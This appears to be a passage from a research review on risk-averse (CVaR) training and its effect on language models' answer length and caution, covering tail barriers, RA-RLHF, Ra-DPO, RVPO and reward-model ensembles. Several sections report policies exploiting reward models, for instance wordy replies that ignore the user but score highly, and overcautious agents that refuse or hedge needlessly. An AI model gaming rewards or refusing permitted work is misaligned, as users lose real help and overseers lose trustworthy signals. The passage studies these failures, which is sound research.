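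(1/αN) · Σ (Rᵢ − q) · gᵢ, over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q.

None of these weights is positive, so the algorithm makes bad episodes less probable but never directly reinforces good ones. Good episodes gain only some of the probability that the bad ones lose.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and α is 5%. If the five worst answers earn −10, −8, −6, −5 and −4, then q is −4 and their weights (reward minus q) are −6, −4, −2, −1 and 0. The model learns to avoid the worst answer most strongly. Now suppose ten of the 100 answers tie for the lowest reward, 0, perhaps because they are stock replies, and the other ninety earn more. The five worst answers then all earn 0, q is also 0, and every weight is 0, so the gradient vanishes. This happens however good the other ninety answers are, because the algorithm discards them.

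Greenberg and colleagues call a block of identical returns at the bottom of the distribution a tail barrier. If the barrier contains more than a fraction α of all episodes, a small change in the policy leaves CVaR itself unchanged, so a more precise estimate of the gradient would not help. Training can resume only if a batch happens to contain unusually few episodes from the barrier. The paper calls the failure to learn from good episodes "blindness to success" and proves that, if the barrier contains a fraction β of episodes, the chance of escaping it within n training steps is at most

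n · e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 5%, β = 25% and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escape in a million steps is below one in ten million. Luck matters more in the example with ten floor answers per hundred, where about 2.4% of batches of 100 would contain fewer than five. The algorithm could then make such answers rarer. Fewer than one in a thousand batches of 400 would allow this, so larger batches make the problem worse.

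Ties are common when a grader uses only a few scores. If it marks answers as pass or fail, plain CVaR training at α = 5% has no gradient as long as at least 5% of a batch fails. A reward model that gives each answer a slightly different score would seldom produce exact ties. If the developer uses a KL penalty, it would still pull the policy towards the starting model. A language model caught behind a tail barrier would therefore probably keep much of its old style rather than stop answering.

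### Why the agent never reached the target

Greenberg and colleagues tested their theory in a maze with a guard. An agent earned 16 points for reaching the target and lost one point per step, up to 32. The short route crossed a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposed a penalty that averaged 32 points. The expected penalty was 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose from the extra steps on the long route, so the short route had the higher average return. But in the worst 5% of crossings the penalty averages about 76 points, so the long route is better under CVaR at the 5% level. Each agent trained for 250 training steps of 400 episodes each.

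| Agent | What it learned | Mean return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | Short route | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | Stays away from the guard and the target | −32 | −32 |
| CVaR with the paper's two remedies | Long route | 2 | −7 |

At the start of training, about 70% of episodes took the short route and 10% the long one. The standard CVaR agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and around the fifteenth batch up to half of its episodes reached the target by the long route. These successes were never among the worst 5% of episodes, so they did not influence training. The worst episodes were now those in which the agent neither met the guard nor reached the target. Because of the limit on step costs, they all had a return of exactly −32, so the gradient was zero in most batches. The policy still changed slightly, mostly because of momentum from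 earlier updates.

The stuck agent had a CVaR of −32 when −7 was possible, so it was stuck because the optimiser had failed, not because the objective favoured inaction. But −32 is still much better than the short route's −63, so in a maze without the long route, inaction would have been the right choice under CVaR. Whether the objective favours inaction therefore depends on whether the agent has a reliable way to succeed.

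The problem also occurs outside policy gradient methods. Greenberg and colleagues trained an agent that learns the whole distribution of returns and chooses actions by their CVaR, and it also ended with a return of −32.

In other tests, standard CVaR training made agents too cautious. In one test, at α = 1%, an agent had to follow an erratic driver closely without hitting the car. It kept so much distance that its CVaR was worse than a risk-neutral agent's. With the paper's remedies, the agent kept a moderate distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and had a 28% lower cost in the tail than both other agents.

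In another task, agents rented servers to handle user requests, and demand peaked suddenly about once every three days. The standard CVaR agent ran eight servers all the time. The improved agent normally ran five and added more during a peak, which reduced the average cost by 33% and the cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 17%. Since the improved agent did better even in the worst episodes, constantly running eight servers was another failure of optimisation. The closest equivalent in text might be attaching a warning to every answer, which would make the answers longer.

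### Ways to let good episodes count

Greenberg and colleagues' first remedy is soft risk scheduling. Training begins with α = 1, so every episode counts, and α falls steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. Halfway through the maze experiment, only the worst 41% of episodes would count. This schedule exposes the optimiser to successful episodes, but on its own it taught the agent the short route. The objective was nearly risk-neutral early in training and favoured that route, and by the time α had fallen, the agent no longer tried the long one. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy had the same result.

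The researchers therefore added a sampler that selects harsher conditions more often, in this case more frequent guards and higher tolls. With both the schedule and the sampler, the optimiser could learn from successful episodes while still encountering the risk. With the sampler alone, the agent still failed to learn from success. Using both requires some control over the training conditions, and a developer who chooses a chatbot's training prompts partly has that control.

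Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, instead build a risk-neutral policy into the agent:

π(a|s) = w(s) · π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) · πₙ(a|s).

Here πₙ is the risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using the adjustable policy in situation s. CVaR training changes π′ and w, while πₙ can learn from every episode. The idea is that caution often matters only at a few points. In the paper's version of the maze, the agent had to choose the longer route near the start, but after that the risk-neutral actions were right. The mixture also reached the goal often enough from the beginning of training to avoid a tail barrier.

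They then tested two simulated walking robots that earned reward for moving away from the origin in either direction, with added noise on one side. The best cautious policy was to walk the other way. The standard CVaR agents ended close to the origin, while the mixture agents walked away from the noise. This looks like another optimisation failure, but blindness to success may not fully explain it. Basic policy gradients perform poorly on these robots, so the researchers used a stronger algorithm for their risk-neutral comparison, but the standard CVaR agent still relied on a basic policy gradient. On the simpler task of balancing a pendulum, the standard CVaR agent learned to do well and to avoid the noisy area.

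Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, left the two robots out of their experiments because a policy could earn high returns there while wandering near the origin. Their own remedy relies on the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. They optimise

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(R) + ω · (average quantile of R between 0 and α).

Both terms have the same value, so the goal does not change, but the algorithm learns differently. It estimates many quantiles of the future return in each situation and updates them with every step of every episode, including successful ones. It can therefore detect that an action improved the predicted returns even if the episode was not among the worst.

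In a maze where the short route was noisy, with α = 10% and only 20 episodes per update, the standard CVaR agent failed again, while the new agent quickly settled on the safe route. In the moon-landing task, only the new agent learned to avoid the noisy side almost every time, and it had the highest CVaR, while the mixture method improved only slightly on standard CVaR. Luo and Delage have not proved that their quantile updates always converge, but they can reduce ω to zero during training so that it ends as ordinary CVaR training.

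Their experiments also tested return capping, which replaces R with the smaller of R and a cap. All episodes contribute to training, and an episode that reaches the cap counts as better than one at the floor. Return capping earned high returns in the maze but did not find the safe route in every run, so an agent that learns to stop doing nothing will not necessarily learn to be cautious.

An agent can also explore more deliberately, by treating actions it has seldom tried as if they had a better chance of the highest possible return. This optimism shrinks as the agent gains experience with an action. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) tested this method in simulations of machine replacement and of treatment for diabetes and HIV. The method found good CVaR policies substantially faster than simpler ways of exploring. For a language model, the equivalent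 would be to try unfamiliar kinds of answers before training settles on a safe one.

### When ending early pays on average

A risk-neutral agent may also stop as soon as it can. If each step has a reward of −1 and reaching a goal ten steps away adds 5, going there has a return of −5, while ending the episode at once has a return of 0. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a more general result for an ideal agent that knows how its environment works. If all rewards are negative and bounded, the agent takes an action that is certain to end its existence whenever one is available, because everything afterwards implicitly counts as zero. Adding a constant that makes all rewards positive reverses this preference.

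*DERAIL* (2020) contains two simple test tasks based on the same effect. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should end the episode at once in the first task, where every reward is −1, and continue as long as possible in the second, where every reward is +1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards short episodes will do well on the first task and badly on the second.

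Short episodes can therefore be a misleading sign of success. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares positive, negative and neutral rewards for agents that learn to imitate an expert. With positive rewards, the agents always continued to the time limit and failed. Negative rewards worked well in tasks that ended only when the agent succeeded, but in a task with several ways to end, they led to shorter episodes and fewer successes than neutral rewards.

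A language model can end its answer at any point, so the same problem can arise if its reward adds up over tokens or claims. In the earlier toy model, any error penalty above 9 points makes the average reward per claim negative, so even a risk-neutral model would do best to make no claims.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that must move around pillars to reach a goal, with penalties at every step for time and for distance from the goal. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the policy trained without an added safety term came to collide 100% of the time. Crashing would have stopped the penalties, so the policy may have learned to crash in order to end episodes early. However, the paper describes the result only as a failure to learn and does not isolate the cause. The researchers then let episodes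 continue after a collision.

In the guarded maze, by contrast, the agent could end an episode early only by reaching the target. The penalty for each step gave it a reason to do so, and early termination cannot explain its failure.

### When caution takes longer

Risk-averse agents often do more than risk-neutral ones when a safer way to succeed exists and the algorithm can find it. In the mazes, they take longer routes to avoid an uncertain penalty. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020) reports a similar result for a variance-averse agent, which avoided the cells with the worst rewards and still reached its goal. Its average reward was comparable to a risk-neutral agent's, and its returns varied less.

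*Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) describes an underwater robot that collects data and delivers it at transmission points. Moving incurs a larger penalty when the robot carries more data, so the worst episodes involve long journeys with a full load. The risk-averse robot made a few extra visits to transmission points to avoid them. A chatbot would be cautious in the same way if it checked a doubtful claim or asked about a user's other medicines before recommending a painkiller, and its answer could well become longer.

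Caution can also mean doing the same task more slowly. *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map* (2022) tests a route planner that accounts for uncertainty in a vehicle's speed on different ground. As the weight on risk rose from 0 to 0.6, the vehicle's average speed fell but the share of successful trips rose from 42% to 72%. The risk-neutral planner tended to take shorter routes through vegetation, while the risk-averse one kept more to dirt tracks.

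The same agent may be thorough in one situation and refuse to act in another. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a person steered a four-legged robot through an obstacle course. With a risk-seeking policy, the robot usually fell on the steep stairs and often crashed when descending into an 85-centimetre-deep pit. With a risk-averse policy, it walked slowly and got down the stairs safely on every attempt, but it refused to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or enter the pit. The objective itself may well explain the refusals, since the robot had a safe way down the stairs but perhaps none into the pit, although better training might have found one.

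## Language models fine-tuned with explicit risk penalties

The limited evidence so far does not show that explicit risk penalties shorten language models' answers. Researchers have fine-tuned models with several such penalties, but most of their experiments measured safety or quality, not length. According to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), a language model should, after risk-sensitive training, abstain or ask for clarification when its possible answers differ widely in meaning. If explicit risk penalties work this way, they lead directly to noncommittal replies.

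### Training on the worst completions

Chaudhary and colleagues adapted CVaR training to RLHF and called the result RA-RLHF. It trains on the lowest-scoring completions across a whole batch of prompts and introduces this selection gradually, using a version of the soft risk scheduling used for the maze agents. They began with a model they had already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so good completions were common from the start.

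The standard CVaR gradient compares each of the worst episodes with the threshold q, so none gets a positive weight. RA-RLHF instead passes the completions it selects to PPO, which compares each one with the prediction of a value network trained only on selected completions. If the network predicts −2 and a completion earns −1, PPO makes that completion more probable, even though it is among the worst in the batch. The algorithm can therefore learn what a less bad answer looks like, and it should be less prone to the blindness to success that held back the maze agents.

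The main tests used GPT-2, an early model with 117 million parameters. In one task, it continued a film review, and a classifier scored how positive the text was. In the other two, it continued online comments or other text, and a classifier scored how non-toxic the result was. The table gives average scores for the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher is better.

| Task | Original GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
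|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between training runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain, because the three RA-RLHF runs had a standard deviation of 0.51. A single run with GPT-J (six billion parameters) improved the film review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

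These numbers describe the hardest prompts, not the worst of many answers to one prompt. Unexpectedly, RA-RLHF also did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, even though it is supposed to give up some average reward. The most likely explanation is that ranking the whole batch together selects hard prompts, which have the most room for improvement. The model may also have moved further from its starting point. As α fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the average sentiment score rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a fixed set of human-written positive reviews, rose from 46.3 to 48.6. So in these experiments risk aversion may have worked mostly by giving the model extra training on hard prompts.

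Chaudhary and colleagues also found that, throughout training, RA-RLHF models generated about as many tokens as ordinary RLHF models, or more. They did not raise their scores by repeating words like "great". On film reviews, the ratio of distinct words to text length was 0.874 for RA-RLHF and 0.887 for ordinary RLHF, and the ratio for distinct word pairs was 0.966 for both.

The published samples do not look noncommittal either. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid and broke off at "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued that the acting was fantastic and that the writer would happily watch the film over and over. This is a definite opinion, although it contradicts the prompt. A risk-averse model's output depends on which text reliably scores well. Emphatic praise is the safest output when a sentiment classifier does the scoring, but a referral to a pharmacist may be the safest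 when the classifier scores medical harm.

The token count is the most direct evidence on length from any of these experiments, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. The researchers capped completions at 48 tokens for film reviews and 32 for the other tasks, or roughly 35 and 25 words, so they could have noticed a collapse into very short text but hardly any lengthening. The tasks also gave the model little reason to stop early. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the completion as countering the negativity of the prompt, which takes some words. A model that continues a film review has no question to answer, so it cannot abstain or get a fact wrong.

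### One model with an adjustable risk level

Liu and colleagues trained a model that takes α as an input, so a developer can change its risk aversion without retraining it. A small network uses α to blend five sets of weight changes, which by default apply to the model's attention layers. Stating the value of α in the prompt worked less well.

Their algorithm does not discard the better answers. It uses another expression for CVaR,

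CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)] },

where η is an adjustable threshold. For the ten ibuprofen rewards and α = 0.2, a threshold of 2 gives 2 − 5 × 0.6 = −1, which is also the average of the two worst answers. Inside the expectation, the dangerous answer contributes −28 and each of the other nine contributes 2. If we leave out the KL penalty and compare these values with their average of −1, training makes the dangerous answer much less probable and the other nine slightly more probable.

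All nine gain equally, although their rewards range from 2 to 9. CVaR therefore provides no incentive to improve an answer that is already above the threshold, whether by adding useful detail or removing padding. Below the threshold, it favours any change that raises the reward. This suggests that, in training on the tail, the depth of ordinary answers could depend mostly on the KL penalty, which keeps them close to the starting model's.

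The most relevant test used Safe-RLHF, a set of prompts covering 19 categories of harm. A separate model estimated the harm in each reply, and the reward was the negative of this estimate. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 replies and averaged the rewards of the worst fraction α. With Pythia-70M, a very small model, the averages were 8.54, 8.71, 9.08 and 9.19 at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These averages would rise with α even if the model's behaviour stayed the same, because a larger α includes more of the better replies.

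A more informative test varies the α given to the model but always averages the worst 20% of replies. This α does control how bad the worst replies are, since the score fell from 8.55 at α = 0.16 to 7.85 at 0.26, 7.12 at 0.34 and 6.12 at 0.46. The untrained model scored −2.83.

The RA-RLHF models that Liu and colleagues trained separately at fixed risk levels, for comparison, can help show whether making the worst replies safer makes replies worse on average. The average over the worst 80% of replies is close to an ordinary average.

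| Risk level in training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive sentiment, worst 20% | Positive sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

For harmlessness, the most risk-averse model did best on both measures. This is possible because the reward counts only harm, so a model that always refuses harmful requests can have both a high average and a small spread. The reward gives no credit for detail, so avoiding detailed but risky answers doesn't lower the score. For film reviews, the model trained at 0.1 had a better tail but a lower near-average score, which is the expected trade-off. However, the standard deviations across training runs were around 0.25, so that difference could be chance.

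The results for larger models are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues list twenty harmlessness scores for their fixed-level models, one for each combination of five training levels and four evaluation levels. Compared with the Pythia-70M scores, all twenty are exactly 0.05 higher with Pythia-2.8B. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eighteen are exactly 0.11 higher and two are 0.12 higher. Separately trained models would hardly ever differ so uniformly, so the tables for these three models should not count as independent confirmations.

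A model with an adjustable α would be ideal for studying length, because a researcher could ask it the same question and change only the risk level. Liu and colleagues measured harm and had another language model rate safety, but they did not measure helpfulness or length. They published sample replies from Pythia-2.8B. When a user asked for help with killing their boss, the reply had 98 words at α = 0.2, 103 at 0.4, 43 at 0.6 and 78 at 0.8. When a user wanted a neighbour's packages, the most risk-averse reply was the shortest, at 67 words, compared with 70 at α = 0.6 and 109 at 0.4. When a parent wanted a school to teach only one race, the reply had 100 words at 0.2, 94 at 0.4 and 93 at 0.6.

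With one reply per setting, the samples cannot establish a trend, but they illustrate how caution can make an answer longer. In the first example, the model refused at the most risk-averse setting, then recommended legal advice, new skills and a conversation with the boss. At α = 0.8 it also refused, but then suggested professional supervision for making the poison. The more cautious reply is safer and quite long, but most of its advice is generic. Refusing was appropriate because all these prompts asked for something objectionable, so the samples do not show whether a low α would also make the model evasive about ordinary questions, such as one about ibuprofen.

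### Risk aversion at every token

The risk measures discussed so far apply once, to the reward for a whole answer. A nested risk measure applies again at each token, which makes it far more conservative. In the earlier toy model with an error penalty of 4 points, ten independent claims have a CVaR of −6.5 at a risk level of 5%. Computing CVaR claim by claim instead gives a total of −40, because each claim's 10% chance of error exceeds the risk level, so every claim counts as wrong. For fifty claims, the CVaR of the whole answer is positive, but the nested CVaR is −200.

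Under a nested measure, independent errors never average out, and each extra claim of this kind lowers the score. If the reward is summed over claims, nested CVaR should favour short answers more strongly than any other objective considered so far. The two methods that apply nested measures to language models do not test this prediction, because they use the measures for somewhat different purposes.

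*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of DPO called Ra-DPO. It applies the risk measure to how far the model's next-token probabilities drift from those of the starting model, rather than to the spread of rewards, which DPO does not sample. For example, if the starting model gives three possible next words probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and training changes them to 55%, 44% and 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.14, because the first two probabilities hardly change. But the third word has become ten times less likely, and the log-ratio for that worst 10% is 2.3. If the third word is the "but" that introduces a warning, a penalty on the tail would protect the warning much better than a penalty on the average.

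This kind of risk aversion preserves the starting model's behavior, including its usual answer length. It should discourage long answers if the starting model writes short ones, and short answers if it writes long ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained small Pythia models on conversations with an assistant and compared their answers with a reference model's, using a win rate that corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. The better version of their method, Ra-DPO, won 55.7% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 44.7%. A method with a similar token-level drift penalty but no risk measure won 52.2%, so the risk measure may account for about 3.5 points.

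Because the win rate is corrected for length, Ra-DPO did not win simply by writing more. The Ra-DPO paper does not report how long the answers were, and its only remark on length is that DPO tends to produce long responses. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* states that a method it calls Risk-Averse DPO suppresses length bias. If this method is Ra-DPO, the length-corrected win rate is weak support for that claim. Zhang, Li and colleagues also warn that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful content, since they designed it to prevent drift.

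*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (2025) addresses harm with separate objectives for helpfulness and safety. Its method first aligns the model with the reward for helpfulness and then adjusts it to satisfy a limit on harm, using nested risk measures in both steps. The paper criticises Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average harm of a model's answers, for often producing replies that are harmless but unhelpful. Safe RLHF is risk-neutral, so excessive caution can arise without any aversion to variance.

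According to its abstract, the new method achieves high helpfulness and strong safety while making rare, severe failures less common. If so, a model trained with even a conservative risk measure can still give useful answers, provided the objective also rewards usefulness. An empty refusal would score well on harm alone, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but poorly on a separate measure of helpfulness.

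### Uneven scores within one answer

Penalising uneven scores across the criteria for a single answer is a different matter, since a developer can make completeness one of the criteria. In RVPO, Montero and colleagues sample a group of answers to each prompt and score each answer on M criteria. They standardise the scores on each criterion within the group, so that Z_j tells how far an answer lies above or below the group's average on criterion j. They then combine these values with a soft minimum:

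A = −(1/k) · log[(1/M) · Σ e^(−kZ_j)] ≈ mean(Z) − (k/2) · Var(Z).

Here the variance is between criteria, and k sets how strongly low scores dominate. For the earlier example of standardised scores of 1, 1 and −2, the approximation and the exact value nearly agree at k = 1, but at k = 2 the approximation gives −2 and the exact value is −1.45. They diverge because the variance penalty grows without limit as k increases, while the soft minimum can never fall below the lowest score.

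The formula also determines which criteria matter most for further improvement. Criterion j has a weight proportional to e^(−kZ_j). In the example, the weak criterion receives 69% of the total weight at k = 0.5, 91% at k = 1 and more than 99% at k = 2. For medical questions, Montero and colleagues raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training, so the objective started as something close to an average and then gave increasing weight to the model's weakest criteria.

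They also tested the explicit variance penalty, mean(Z) − b · Var(Z), which has the same flaw as the mean-variance objective for whole answers. With b = 1, the value they used for medicine, any criterion scoring more than half a point above the answer's own average has a negative weight, so doing better on it lowers the total. An answer that explained everything clearly but left out a warning could raise its score by explaining less clearly. The soft minimum avoids this because all its weights are positive.

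Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 20,000 medical prompts, with five runs per method. GPT-4o mini checked the answers to each prompt against 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria. The trained models were then tested on the 5,000 questions in HealthBench. In the table, "best" is the highest score among six checkpoints in each run and "final" is the score at the end of training, both averaged over runs.

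| Model size | Average of criteria: best, final | Soft minimum: best, final | One overall grade: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.167, 0.072 |
| 7 billion | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.196, 0.160 |
| 14 billion | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.254, 0.217 | 0.242, 0.143 |

At 14 billion parameters, training on the soft minimum gave a score of 0.254, compared with 0.207 for training on the average of the same criteria. But training on a judge's single overall grade for each answer, with no variance penalty, gave 0.242. The difference of 0.012 between the soft minimum and the single grade is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The soft minimum has a clearer advantage over the average at the end of training, when models trained on the average had lost most of their earlier gains.

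At seven billion parameters, the explicit variance penalty did as well as the soft minimum, with a best score of 0.215 and a final score of 0.160, but with the smallest model its final score was only 0.023. The penalty's negative weights may be part of the reason, although the experiment did not isolate their effect.

The scores on separate parts of HealthBench are a better guide to depth than the total. At every size, models trained on the average scored lowest on completeness and about three to four times as high on communication quality. In a single run with the seven-billion-parameter model, the soft minimum improved completeness, accuracy and awareness of context but made communication quality and instruction following somewhat worse, a shift away from short, smooth and noncommittal answers.

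The soft minimum gives most of the weight to omissions that an average would hide, so the model can gain more by adding the missing content than by polishing its prose. Montero and colleagues did not report answer lengths, so we cannot tell how many extra words the added content took. The finding also comes from one run, whereas the total scores come from five.

The formula does not inherently favour depth. If the weakest criterion were brevity, or the absence of unsupported claims, the same penalty would encourage the model to cut text. A developer who wants deeper answers therefore has to include criteria that only a deeper answer can satisfy. The model also has to satisfy those criteria occasionally to learn from them. If all 16 answers to a prompt omit the same warning, their scores on that criterion are the same, so the algorithm has no signal to teach the model to include it.

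Standardising the scores also cancels any weights applied to them beforehand. The training data gave essential criteria a weight of 1 and optional ones a weight of 0.3, but multiplying yes-or-no scores by these weights has no effect because standardising divides them out again. An answer therefore loses as much for omitting an optional detail as for omitting an equally common essential one, which could train the model to cover everything. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights after standardising and averaged the criteria, a single run finished at its best score, 0.213. A run with the soft minimum and the weights applied beforehand peaked at 0.230 and finished at 0.204, but applying the weights afterwards lowered these scores to 0.192 and 0.078. Applying the weights after standardising may therefore provide some of the benefit of penalising variance, although the two did not work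 well together in these runs.

The soft minimum is also sensitive to k. In single runs with the seven-billion-parameter model, a constant k of 5 gave a best score of 0.241, and k = 1 gave 0.194. Raising k from 1 to 2 during training gave a best score of 0.143 and a final score of zero, although raising it from 0.5 to 2 worked well. Scores in these runs did not rise or fall steadily with risk aversion, so a developer could not predict answer quality from k alone.

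Concentrating on the lowest score is risky if the judge is unreliable. Montero and colleagues tested this by flipping the judge's verdict on one criterion at random half the time. A strict minimum then gave that criterion about 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and the soft minimum about 1.2 times, even though its verdicts were now random. The test found no clear effect on HealthBench scores, but it used only the smallest model and purely random errors. A judge that consistently mistakes long answers for complete ones would be a more serious problem, because the model could learn to exploit that error.

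### Disagreement between reward models

Penalising disagreement between several reward models is meant to catch errors that only some of them make. Suppose five reward models give a detailed answer about ibuprofen scores of 9, 8, 7, 7 and 3, and all five score a referral to a pharmacist at 5. The detailed answer has a higher mean (6.8) and median (7). But its mean minus one standard deviation is 4.8 and its minimum is 3, so the short, noncommittal referral ranks higher under both cautious rules.

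Now suppose the model can also write a page of generalities, and all five reward models give it an inflated score of 8. The page then has the highest score under all four rules. There is no disagreement to penalise, because all five reward models make the same error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this problem in practice. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using a different random seed each time. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size. They grouped these into ensembles whose members either had different pretraining seeds or differed only in fine-tuning.

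All these reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones picked the summary people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely, but they also overrated the same answers. Fine-tuning a policy to maximize one reward model's score increased the disagreement, because it moved the policy towards answers unlike those in the training data.

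Preferences depend only on differences between rewards, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its preferences. But the constant can change which answer wins when answers are ranked by their minimum score across models. Suppose model A gives a short answer 1 and a detailed one 3, while model B gives them 2 and 0. The lowest scores are 1 and 0, so the short answer wins. If B added 10 to both its scores, the lowest scores would be 1 and 3, both from A, and the detailed answer would win. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two rewards in a pair close to zero.

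The reward models' scores were combined in four ways: the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum. Ensembles were more robust to reward hacking than single reward models. Diversity among the reward models also mattered, as ensembles with different pretraining seeds were the most robust. The minimum, which is the most risk-averse of the four rules, generally did worse than the others.

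These methods did not remove errors that all the reward models shared. Summaries became too long when the researchers trained for overall quality, and too short when they trained for factual consistency with the source. A model trained to be a helpful assistant overused formulaic answer formats. In one published example, every reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not respond to the user.

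Whether length increased or decreased thus depended on the reward. For factual consistency, the reward was a model's estimate of whether the source supported the summary. A shorter summary contains fewer statements that could lack support, so even a risk-neutral objective can favor shortening. For overall quality, the reward models were trained on human preferences and apparently overvalued length. An uncertainty penalty cannot correct either tendency when the reward models share it.

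These results qualify those of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which reported that ensembles were effective against reward hacking. That paper used synthetic preference labels and reward models that shared their pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for the two tasks with preference data and examined the specific ways policies exploited the rewards.

Later work has reduced the computing power that ensembles need, either by fine-tuning only small additions to a shared model or by averaging the weights of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that these methods vary only the fine-tuning. The ensemble members start from the same pretrained model, so they are more likely to share its errors. Other researchers calculate how uncertain a reward is and train on the lowest plausible value. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, this accounts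 for the limited sample of preferences, but not for what the reward model learned in pretraining.

Uncertainty penalties could still make answers less committal where reward models give similar scores to generalities but differing scores to specific advice. None of these experiments measured commitment, so how often this happens is unknown. A simple test would be to compare the spread of scores for a definite answer with the spread for a hedged version of the same length. If the hedged version had the smaller spread across many questions, penalising that spread would favour hedging without necessarily shortening answers.

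## Why preference-tuned models write long, structured answers

Fine-tuning on human preferences usually makes answers longer, even when the objective does not account for risk. A developer who adds a variance penalty is therefore often adding it to a reward that already favours length. Whether the penalty shortens answers depends on which kinds of long answer consistently get a high reward.

### How a slight preference for length grows

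Length bias begins in the preference data. Raters often choose the longer of two answers, partly because rating instructions favour informative answers, which usually need more words (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*). A reward model trained on these choices can predict many of them from length alone. Fine-tuning then makes long answers more probable, including those whose extra words add nothing.

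Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured these steps in an early experiment with Llama-7B and PPO. They used three datasets: WebGPT (long-form questions with human ratings), Stack (technical questions with answers ranked by user votes), and RLCD (conversations with artificially generated preferences).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
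| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations are across eight answers to the same prompt, so they do not arise merely because some questions need longer answers. For the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose within bands, so nearly all the gain came from writing more.

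The reward models had exaggerated a modest imbalance towards longer answers in the data. Singhal and colleagues tracked the scores during training and found that the two answers in most pairs kept nearly equal scores. When a reward model confidently scored one answer higher, it was usually the longer one, whether or not that answer was preferred in the data. Length was probably easier to learn than quality.

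Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than PPO. The judges may have favoured length, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the length-trained WebGPT answers averaged only 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight samples gave 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. They suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more.

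The KL-penalised objective also explains how a weak preference can have a large effect. If rewards and lengths roughly follow a joint normal distribution under the starting model, the best policy's average length exceeds the starting model's by

ρ · σ_r · σ_ℓ / β,

where ρ is the correlation between reward and length, and σ_r and σ_ℓ are their standard deviations. Suppose answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is only 0.1. An extra 100 tokens then brings 0.2 points on average, enough to win 55% of comparisons. At β = 0.04, the value that Singhal and colleagues normally used, the best average length is 325 tokens. At 0.12, their stronger setting, it is 242. Real training may stop well before the optimum, but nothing in this calculation involves aversion to risk.

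### Newer reward models

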